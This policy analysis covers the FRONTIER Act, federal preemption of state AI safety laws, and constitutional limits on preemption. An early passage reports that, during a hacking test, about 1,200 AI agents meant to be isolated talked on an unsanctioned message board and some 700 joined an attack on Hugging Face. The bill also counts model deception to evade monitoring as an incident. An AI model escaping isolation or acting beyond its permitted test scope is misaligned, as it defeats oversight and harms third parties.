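The bill cuts the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. It also requires large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The June draft had only set up a channel for such reports.

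The June draft also counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as an incident, but the FRONTIER Act does not. The Act adds two kinds of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These reporting rules could have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. If the agents ran on a frontier model, the June draft would have required a report within 15 days, because this was plainly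 a failure of safety measures. The FRONTIER Act would have given OpenAI only 72 hours, but the company might have argued that the episode was not a "loss of control", a term the bill leaves undefined.

#### Power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a technical assessment. Normally the developer would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger left too little time for it.

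If the Secretary served such an order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If it made the request on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April at the latest. Before then, the Secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order, which would extend the suspension into July. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

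The developer could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the model would stay suspended during the case unless the judge decided otherwise. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. By comparison, a developer that had just reached the $5 billion threshold for a very large company would take in about $4.6 million a day. The ordinary fine of up to $1 million a day would hurt that developer, but a company several times its size could easily bear it.

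This power depends on one political appointee, the Secretary. Reviewers would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but they could not make the Secretary act, and state officials could not issue an order. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk only through this procedure. Developers would benefit from a fixed procedure because they would at least know what the government could order and where to appeal. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, written about the June draft, cites a dispute in which Anthropic withdrew models from all its users to avoid the risk of noncompliance.

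#### Start dates and thresholds

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a developer follows its plan | Twice a year, by licensed reviewers | Yearly, by any qualified independent auditor |
| Check that the plan is good enough | Twice a year, over $500 million in revenue | At least twice a year, very large developers only |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
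| Maximum daily fine | $1 million | $1 million, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Duties begin | Within a year for plans and audits | Within a year for plans and yearly audits, later for licensed reviews |
| Duties and preemption end | After three years | No end date |

Neither the preemption nor the duties in the FRONTIER Act would expire. The preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's, but it would take effect on enactment, while some of the duties would start much later.

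If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have had until 30 June to write its rules. Plans and yearly audits would have been due by 1 January 2028. Reviews by licensed organizations would not have been due until a year after the department first licensed one that was able to take a client. If it had done so in October 2027, the reviews would not have been due until October 2028. If it had never licensed one, the reviews would never have been due, and the states would still have been unable to require their own. The bill specifies no budget for the office that would do the licensing and has no clause ending preemption if the federal duties fail.

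The department could also narrow the federal rules later by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but it could not lower them. Suppose a company needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model today and later learns to train an equally capable one with a third of that. The new model would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

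#### Progress in the House

House leaders sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no further action in early September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face incident, new language on containing models.

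There is no sign that he got either. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterm elections. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to seek unanimous consent for a much smaller bill that would require developers to have a "kill switch" for their AI models. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would let the developer, not the government, decide whether to turn off a model. Kennedy thought anything broader would be impossible before the elections and probably in the lame-duck session too.

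### Anthropic's draft and Trahan's call for a floor

On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill showed the public what one leading developer would accept. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Anthropic's draft would not require the organizations that evaluate developers to have a federal license. One argument for this is that the FRONTIER Act's most important reviews cannot start until the Commerce Department licenses an evaluator. But licensing lets the government reject evaluators who depend on the industry for money or lack the skill to find a problem. Without it, a developer could more easily choose a lenient evaluator.

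Anthropic also proposed that the government could block a model only by showing a judge an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision later. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, so going to court first might add little delay, but it could make the government's burden of proof much heavier. Officials might have to persuade a judge of a technical danger while the developer held most of the evidence, and the model would stay in use until they succeeded. The developer, however, would be safer from an order that the Secretary issued by mistake or for political reasons.

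The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The draft reflects only one company's position, but it suggests that even a developer that publicly supports regulation wanted to give up less in exchange for preemption than Obernolte and Trahan had proposed.

Trahan moved in the opposite direction on 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, when she called for the FRONTIER Act's preemption to be a floor that states could exceed. If the rest of the bill stayed as it was, developers would have to meet its audit, reporting and emergency rules everywhere, and Jefferson could require a faster report or a more demanding audit. State rules would remain in force if federal duties arrived late or failed, which would remove most of the danger from such a delay or failure. But developers would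 lose much of what they were getting from the bargain, because they would have federal rules on top of state ones, and Obernolte or the White House might see little reason to support that.

### Why the federal duties grew

The budget bill of 2025 included no federal duties for AI developers. The unpublished defense-bill clause may have come with a narrow set of standards. The two House proposals of 2026, neither part of a must-pass bill, included audits and incident reports, and the second added a power to stop a model. This pattern may suggest that supporters offer more once they lose the protection of a must-pass bill, but does not establish it.

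Procedure explains some of the change, since the Byrd rule discouraged safety duties in the budget bill and the sponsors of a stand-alone bill have to offer Senate Democrats something. But the defense bill also needed Democratic votes and could legally have carried safety duties. The White House package of June 2026 didn't depend on a must-pass bill either, and its federal rules were mainly for online platforms. Who wrote the text seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of bill. Trahan is a Democrat whom safety groups watch closely, so she could hardly have put her name to a plain moratorium.

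State legislatures had also given Congress laws to copy. When the House passed its moratorium in May 2025, no state had enacted a frontier-model law like the one California later enacted. A year later, Trahan's office could name such laws in California, New York and Illinois as the ones it wanted to make national. The state laws are probably the best explanation for the June draft's transparency rules, which closely resemble theirs.

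The sponsors released the June draft a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the AI incidents of 2026 explain less of it than one might expect. The incidents may have influenced the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. But that bill's text dates from 22 July, and Subramanyam was still trying to add containment rules a month later, which suggests that the sponsors did not write the bill mainly in response to the attack.

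The election came too late to have directly shaped either House text, although the sponsors may have expected Democrats to gain seats. It explains Trahan's November proposal much better. In June she needed Republican leaders to bring a bill to the floor, and preemption was part of what she offered in return. From January 2027 her own party will decide which bills the House votes on, so she can ask for the federal duties and offer less in return, at least until the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

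## Which state safety laws each preemption clause would remove

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would probably stop California from enforcing most of its main law on AI developers. Under the federal floor Trahan proposed in November, California might keep that law. The 2025 clauses would have removed far more, including state rules on hiring software and chatbots, without replacing them with federal rules. These differences come from a few phrases in each text.

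### Five state laws in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to the statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that the House bills of 2026 later copied. All of them must publish basic facts about a new model when they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident could soon kill or badly hurt someone, they have only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.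 The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but a company's plan must describe how it uses outside assessors. Theft or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would probably have had to report to California only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its monitoring.

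Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties, with the heaviest on large developers, and the $500 million revenue threshold is the same as California's. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, so New York could tighten some requirements without another vote in the legislature.

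In May 2026 Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act, less than seven weeks before the act was due to start, and replaced it with SB 26-189. The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists its main subjects as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. For example, an employer that rejects applicants largely because of a scoring program would have to tell them about it. But the employer would no longer have the 2024 act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The law also voids contract clauses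 that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026). It is part of Colorado's consumer protection statute, under which penalties can generally reach $20,000 per violation.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 targets voice deepfakes. It bars anyone from using any technology to copy an artist's voice without permission, and it also covers companies that distribute tools made mainly for that purpose. Victims can sue, and prosecutors can charge violations as misdemeanors.

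California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is the newest of the five. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must have procedures for users in crisis, give parents controls, and let outside auditors check how safe the product is for children (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Verb, object, savings clause and duration

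The House moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI, which includes nearly any rule written about the technology. Section 9(b) in the House text of the FRONTIER Act covers only laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. In September 2026, California set up state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These systems mainly place requirements on evaluators and auditors, so they would probably survive section 9(b). But they would be less useful if California could not require developers to hire the evaluators it certified.

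The Blackburn–Cruz text used the same verbs as the House text but added a burden test to its savings clause. A judge can often tell from a statute's text whether it imposes an obligation, but deciding whether it imposes an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI would also require evidence of compliance costs and something to compare them with. A child-safety audit might cost a large chatbot company almost nothing relative to its revenue but put a small one out of business, and the text did not specify which company's burden would count.

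Each clause's reach also depends on what it stops states from regulating. The House text covered laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, so it applied to rules for employers that use hiring software as well as for the companies that write it. The Great American AI Act of June 2026 was narrower, covering laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. Even so, Roll Call reported that Trahan's office expected it to displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI content.

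Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is narrower still. It lists three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how developers handle that risk, and incident reporting. California's training-data law would probably survive, because the summaries it requires barely concern catastrophic risk. The sponsors narrowed the preemption during seven weeks of feedback on the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had opposed that draft, still wanted changes, judging by the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

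The incident reporting part is broader than the other two. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without requiring that the model be a frontier model or the risk catastrophic. Suppose a state required a company with a modest medical model to report when hackers altered the model. Section 9(b) might block that rule, even though the company would have no federal duty to report because its model falls below 10²⁶ operations. A court could avoid this result by relying on the heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", but changing "an AI model" to "a frontier model" in the text would be safer.

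A savings clause can exempt a law that the preemption clause's verb and object would otherwise cover. Both the Blackburn–Cruz text and section 9 list child protection, but Blackburn–Cruz required a child-safety law to be generally applicable and pass the burden test. Section 9 exempts laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms caused by AI systems, without either condition. Adam's Law clearly fits that description, but it is hard to call generally applicable because it regulates only companion chatbots.

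If the House clause had become law with the rest of the budget bill on 4 July 2025, it would have blocked enforcement until July 2035. The five-year version would have blocked it until July 2030, but only in states that took the money. Both versions barred states only from enforcing their laws, so a legislature could still have passed a law to be enforced after the pause ended. Section 9(b) also bars states from adopting such laws, and it has no end date.

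### Laws written about AI and "generally applicable" laws

Most preemption proposals spare "generally applicable" laws. The phrase suggests a distinction between a fraud statute that covers every business and a special rule for AI companies, but Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found very little agreement among experts on what it means beyond that. He thought it safe to assume that a generally applicable law does not single out AI, so SB 53 would probably not qualify. For harder cases, he found no court decisions that help much in predicting how a judge would apply the phrase to AI.

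The ELVIS Act is a hard case because its text covers any technology that copies a voice, including ordinary recording, but Tennessee passed it in 2024 because AI had made convincing copies easy to produce. A judge who looks only at the text would probably call the act generally applicable, but one who considers the legislature's purpose or which companies bear the cost might not.

Suppose a state is choosing between two bills. One forbids using AI to imitate a person's voice without consent, and the other forbids imitating it by any means. Both would apply to nearly the same defendants, since few people use human impressionists to commit fraud. If a court looked only at the text, the state could avoid preemption by deleting the word "AI". That would not help if the court looked at the law's effects, and many older laws might also be preempted. A privacy statute from the 1990s, for example,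 could burden a company that trains models on personal data much more than a company that sells furniture.

A savings clause that protects only general laws pushes states toward regulating more people than they need to. Colorado's new law refers to automated technology, but a state could in principle require notice and an explanation for every rejected applicant, whether a person or a program made the decision. Federal credit law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, however they reached the decision. But a state rule this broad would bind thousands of small landlords and employers who use no software. SB 53 could not be made general in this way, because it is about training very large models and nothing outside AI resembles that closely enough.

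Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act exempts from preemption generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". There would still be arguments about what counts as targeting, but they would matter less than under the 2025 texts, because the Act would not preempt state laws outside the three listed subjects anyway.

### The five laws under the four clauses

The table treats each clause as if it were in force now. The House column uses the text the House passed in May 2025. The Blackburn–Cruz column applies only to states that accepted the new broadband money, since other states could have kept all their laws. Trahan's proposal has appeared only as a summary, without a redrafted clause, so the last column assumes it covers the same three subjects as section 9(b).

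| State law | House, 2025 | Blackburn–Cruz, 2025 | FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Removed | Removed | Mostly removed, but doubtful because of the word "new" | Doubtful: stronger than the bill on some points and weaker on others |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Removed | Removed | Mostly removed, with the same doubt | Doubtful, with a better chance than SB 53 |
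| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Removed | Probably removed | Stands | Stands |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Doubtful, though criminal penalties stand | Doubtful: named subject, but may fail the burden test | Stands | Stands |
| Adam's Law (California) | Removed, apart from any criminal penalties | Doubtful: named subject, but written only for chatbots | Stands | Stands |

Colorado could have argued that SB 26-189 survived Blackburn–Cruz, because the text's exceptions named laws on unfair or deceptive practices and SB 26-189 is part of the state's consumer protection statute. But the preemption clause expressly covered automated decision systems, and the Colorado law's duties apply only to automated technology. A court would probably have given that more weight than the law's place in the state code.

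Arnold and Bullock disagree with the R Street Institute about whether state laws on the subjects named in Blackburn–Cruz also had to pass its burden test. The ELVIS Act and Adam's Law would have had a good chance of surviving if they did not have to pass the test, and a much poorer one if they did. Under the House text, Tennessee could still have prosecuted people who broke the ELVIS Act. A singer's civil lawsuit was less secure, because the House text spared a requirement in a general law only if it applied in the same way to comparable systems without AI.

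The most important doubt in the table concerns one word of section 9(b), which bars states from adopting or enforcing a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. The sponsors' intention is clear from a summary of the bill by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which describes the clause as "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. But courts look mainly at a statute's text, and the text does not name any of these laws.

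California could argue that "new" means created after the federal act. SB 53 would then stand, and the state would lose only the power to strengthen it. The state could also argue that an obligation is new only if it goes beyond the federal ones, which would let it keep enforcing duties that match them. A developer would cite the sponsors' summary and reply that Congress would have had little reason to bar states from "enforcing" such laws if it had meant to keep the existing ones. But the developer's reading makes the word "new" almost redundant, and courts try to avoid such readings. The sponsors could settle the matter by naming the three statutes or giving a cutoff date.

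Parts of SB 53 might survive even on the developer's reading. Its whistleblower protections restrict how a company treats its employees, which is not one of the three subjects. SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. Section 9 clearly covers publishing the plan, but following it is not disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. California might therefore lose the power to require a published plan but still be able to punish a company for breaking the one it had published under federal law. A company would argue that the two duties belong together. The RAISE Act raises the same question.

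Section 9(b) is a far smaller threat to Colorado's law, Tennessee's law and Adam's Law than the 2025 texts were. The three laws' subjects are not on its list, and the savings clause supports them. A savings clause does not always rule out implied preemption, as the 2000 Honda case showed, but none of them obviously conflicts with a federal duty to manage catastrophic risk.

### Who decides that a state law is "more protective"

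According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan's bill would set a floor, preempting state laws that are weaker than the bill and keeping those that are more protective. One thing to watch in the next Congress, the outlet says, is who would decide which state laws are more protective. If the statute does not assign that decision, judges will make it when a state sues a developer or a developer asks a court to block a state law. Courts in different parts of the country could then rule differently on similar laws.

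The federal FRONTIER Act would be stricter than California's SB 53 on incident reporting. It would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and would count the theft of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt. But unlike SB 53, it would not protect whistleblowers.

The two laws also cover different companies. A developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI development over three years is large under SB 53 but not under the FRONTIER Act, which requires at least $1 billion in such spending. California would make this company publish a safety plan, while the federal government would not. A developer that earned $60 million last year and spent $2 billion over the three years would have to publish a plan under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53.

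If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it might find SB 53 weaker and remove all of it, including the whistleblower protections. If it compared them provision by provision, it would remove only the 15-day deadline. The second method fits the purpose of a floor much better, so Congress would do well to require it. The RAISE Act would fare better than SB 53 under either method, because its deadline already matches the federal one and state officials can write further rules. But its deadline also raises a question about ties, because Jefferson's three-day deadline is the same as the federal 72 hours and so is neither more nor less protective.

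Existing federal privacy laws differ on who decides whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Federal health-privacy law lets states keep privacy rules that are "more stringent". The Department of Health and Human Services defined that phrase in a regulation, and courts apply the definition in disputes. Under the financial privacy law of 1999, an agency decides, either on its own or in response to a petition. That agency is now the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An agency can give one answer for the whole country, but states have reason to be wary of this approach because no state won its petition to the FCC over mobile-phone rates in the 1990s. If the Commerce Department made the decision for AI, an administration hostile to state laws could find that very few of them are more protective.

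SB 53 lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting requirement by following a federal rule instead. California's Office of Emergency Services must first designate the federal rule as "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and the developer must tell the office that it will follow that rule. Breaking the federal rule would then violate SB 53 too, so California could punish a failure even if federal officials did not. This works only for incident reports, and only if Congress leaves the state law in force, but it shows that a federal minimum standard need not make companies satisfy two sets of reporting rules.

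Some state rules are hard to rank by how protective they are. For example, a state might require developers to publish more detail about how they test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. That would help outside researchers check the developers' work, but it could also help someone misuse the model. Whether the rule is "more protective" depends on which effect the judge or agency thinks is larger, so Congress would also need to define what a state law has to protect.

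### State bills under the threat of preemption

A preemption clause could affect state law even without passing, if state legislators weaken or drop bills because they expect Congress to override them. Neither New York nor Colorado is a strong example of this, though both weakened AI laws in the six months after President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI regulation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, even though the moratorium was then before the US Senate. Governor Hochul signed the act within days of the president's order, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), after legislators had agreed to change it. The changes cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. They also replaced a threshold based on $100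 million in computing costs with California's definitions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, attribute the final RAISE Act's similarity to SB 53 to the "Sacramento Effect", the tendency of other states to follow California. The change in RAISE's developer tiers supports this explanation. In October 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) showed that SB 53 had two tiers of developer and RAISE had one, but the final RAISE Act has two. If Hochul had mainly feared preemption, copying SB 53 would have given her little protection, because a federal law broad enough to remove one would probably remove both. The threat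 of preemption may still have influenced her indirectly, since matching laws weaken the complaint that companies face a patchwork of state rules.

Colorado is a more plausible example. The president's order criticized the state's 2024 act by name for banning algorithmic discrimination, and the new law dropped the duty to prevent it. The privacy group EPIC complained that the state had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But efforts to change the act began long before the order. Governor Jared Polis asked for revisions when he signed it in 2024, according to the National Law Review. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that attempts to amend it failed in 2025, and the state had already postponed its start from February to June 2026.

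xAI and the Justice Department then challenged the act in court. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed the replacement seventeen days later, before any court had decided whether the old law was valid. The approaching start date and the court order gave legislators an immediate reason to act, whereas Congress had no preemption bill close to passage. Pressure from Washington was probably part of the cause, since the Justice Department was one of the challengers, but it came through a lawsuit against an existing law rather than the prospect of a new federal statute.

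Industry lobbying is harder to separate from the threat of preemption, because some of the same groups were behind both. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed California's SB 53 unless it was amended, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In Washington, D.C., both had promoted the idea of a pause on state AI laws. A company that tells a state legislator to expect federal preemption is also asking for a weaker bill, and the legislator may give way because of the lobbying or because of the expected preemption.

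*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the federal draft Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would have preempted SB 53, a California law the company had supported. Anthropic later promised to revise the wording.

California shows little sign of being deterred by the threat of preemption. In September 2026 alone, Newsom signed the laws on AI evaluators and auditors, thirteen child online-safety bills and a ban on firing decisions made solely by AI. The threat may be affecting what kinds of laws states pass more than how many. Both the Blackburn–Cruz text and section 9 tried to exempt child-safety laws, which gives legislators worried about preemption a reason to work on them. But child safety is also popular with voters in both parties, and states would probably have passed many of these laws anyway.

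## Constitutional limits, and preemption attempted without a statute

After negotiators left AI preemption out of the defense bill in December 2025, President Trump turned to executive action. He could direct federal agencies to sue states and withhold grants, but he could not cancel a state law himself. Only Congress could do that, and lawyers disagreed about whether it could bar state AI rules without writing any of its own, and about how far it could use federal money to get states to drop theirs.

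### Barring state rules without writing federal ones

Congress can regulate people and companies, but under the Supreme Court's anticommandeering doctrine it cannot order states to regulate them. In 1992 the Court struck down a federal law that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or pass certain laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering*. In 1997 the Court struck down a requirement that state police run background checks on handgun buyers.

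*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the anticommandeering doctrine to federal orders that forbid states to act. New Jersey wanted to allow sports betting, but a federal statute barred most states from authorizing it. The Court held that the provision at issue was commandeering because it only controlled what state legislatures could do and did not ban betting itself.

A broad reading of that ruling would threaten many ordinary preemption clauses. The 1978 airline deregulation statute, for example, provides that a state may not enforce laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. The Court answered that the phrasing does not matter if the clause in substance restricts private parties or gives them rights. It read the airline clause as giving airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct", subject only to federal limits.

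The House's 2025 AI moratorium was also written as a ban on state enforcement, so its validity depended on whether a court would compare it to the betting provision or to the airline clause. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* argues that it was plainly commandeering, because it regulated no private conduct and no federal framework governed AI, whereas airlines operated under a comprehensive federal scheme. The article adds that AI companies would have gained freedom only as a side effect of restricting the states, and that if this were enough for preemption, nothing would distinguish preemption from commandeering.

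Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, takes the opposite view, although he thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be bad policy. He points out that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because the accompanying federal rules were too limited. The Court has also struck down state laws, such as an Illinois rule about truck mudflaps, for burdening interstate commerce too heavily when there was no federal law on the subject. Riggs reasons that if the Constitution can remove a state rule without replacing it, Congress can too. He adds that if Congress repealed the federal duties accompanying a valid preemption clause, it would be odd for the repeal to turn the clause into an unlawful command to the states.

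Riggs probably has the better argument. The betting provision forced states to keep a prohibition, so it gave private parties no new freedom. The moratorium would have freed AI companies from state rules, much as the airline clause freed airlines. A court could therefore uphold the moratorium and still strike down the betting provision. But the Supreme Court has not ruled on a clause that lifts state rules from an industry without its own federal regulatory scheme. Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy* argues that the Court's recent decisions show a deepening commitment to state autonomy, so the moratorium's supporters could not have been sure of winning.

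A freeze that applies only to new state laws also makes it hard to say what conduct Congress has protected. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then freezes new state AI laws, and Montana passes the same ban. The freeze blocks Montana's ban but leaves California's in force, so only students in Montana may use AI for their essays. Riggs answers that Congress can give people a right not to be subject to a certain kind of law. The airline clause works this way, since an airline can still be liable under a general state law for something it does when setting fares.

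The House moratorium avoided this problem by covering old and new laws alike. The 1998 internet tax ban had the problem because it let states keep older taxes on internet access. Some scholars think *Murphy* would invalidate even that ban, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive and Likely Unconstitutional*. Keeping existing state laws in force would make an AI freeze more politically acceptable, but would also give its opponents another argument in court. Riggs suggests reducing the risk by writing the clause as an immunity for anyone sued under a state AI law passed after a certain date. *Murphy* is less of a threat to a bill such as the FRONTIER Act, which puts federal duties on the developers themselves.

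### Conditions on federal money

Congress can pay states to do things it cannot order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Such a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, and relate to the purpose of the money. It must not require the state to violate another part of the Constitution, and the pressure on the state must not amount to compulsion.

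*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) gave that last limit some force. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and states that refused the expansion could lose all their Medicaid money. The Court held that Congress could withhold the expansion money from those states but not their existing funds.

That distinction applies to the dispute over Senator Ted Cruz's broadband condition in 2025. A condition limited to the new $500 million would very probably have been constitutional, because the amounts were small and states could have read the terms before taking the money. The link between the money and state AI laws was also close enough, because states could have spent the money on AI systems. In *Dole*, the Court accepted a link between highway money and the drinking age. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary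 of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025) called AI and broadband "unrelated areas of policy", even though it favored a moratorium.

It would have been much harder to argue that states had notice of a condition on the $42.45 billion already promised. States had joined BEAD, the federal broadband program, under a statute that did not mention AI, and the Court has said that Congress may not surprise states with new conditions after they accept. Senators could not agree on whether the text applied to the older money, so a state could hardly have known what it was accepting.

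Coercion would have been harder to prove. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, uses West Virginia as an example of a heavily exposed state. Its annual budget is $20.4 billion, and its original BEAD allocation was about $1.2 billion. The table assumes that the new money would have been divided in the same proportions as the old.

| Money at risk | Share of one year's state budget | Supreme Court |
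|---|---|---|
| Highway funds in *Dole* | Under 0.5% | Allowed |
| West Virginia's share of the new money in 2025 | About 0.07% | No ruling |
| West Virginia's leftover BEAD money | About 2.8% | No ruling |
| West Virginia's whole BEAD allocation | About 6% | No ruling |
| Medicaid funds in *NFIB* | Over 10% | Struck down |

Medicaid money also arrives every year, while a BEAD grant comes once, so even a threat to the whole grant would have been milder than the one in *NFIB*. Like that threat, though, it would have used an existing program to force agreement to something new.

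### Executive Order 14365

The day after the defense bill appeared without a moratorium, Trump promised a "ONE RULE" order, Quinlan reported. He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it gave federal officials these tasks:

- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
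- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and deny some broadband money to the states that had them.
- Other agencies were to consider whether they could make discretionary grants depend on a state's agreement not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
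- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal law on deception preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress that spared state laws on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI.

The exemptions in the last item applied only to the proposed bill. The task force could still challenge a state's child-safety law.

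None of this changed what a company had to do under state law. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the task force could have an effect only after Commerce referred a law, the Justice Department sued, and a judge blocked the law. But the order let the department skip the referral. The department joined its first case in late April, when Commerce's list, due on 11 March 2026, had apparently still not appeared. The delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission, whose deadline ran from the list's publication.

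#### The leftover broadband money

In June 2025 NTIA, the agency that runs BEAD, canceled the state plans it had already approved and made states seek cheaper bids. This left about $21 billion unspent. Trump's condition applied to that remainder, not to the grants for building networks.

The administration relied on a part of the BEAD statute that lets NTIA approve spending plans only if they are "in the public interest" and advance the program's purposes. It argued that AI increases demand for fast internet connections, so state laws that hold back AI make the new networks less valuable. McGrail thinks the states have the better reading. Congress divided the money by formula and required NTIA to redistribute unused funds by the same formula, which would serve little purpose if the agency could exclude states whose policies it disliked. He adds that under the administration's theory, NTIA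 could also withhold money from states that restrict cryptocurrency, because cryptocurrency uses the internet too.

Courts also expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a question of great economic importance or attaches conditions to state grants. The BEAD statute never mentions AI, so the notice test from *Dole* in effect becomes a question of whether Congress authorized the condition at all. Cruz's version would have passed that test more easily because Congress would have written the condition itself.

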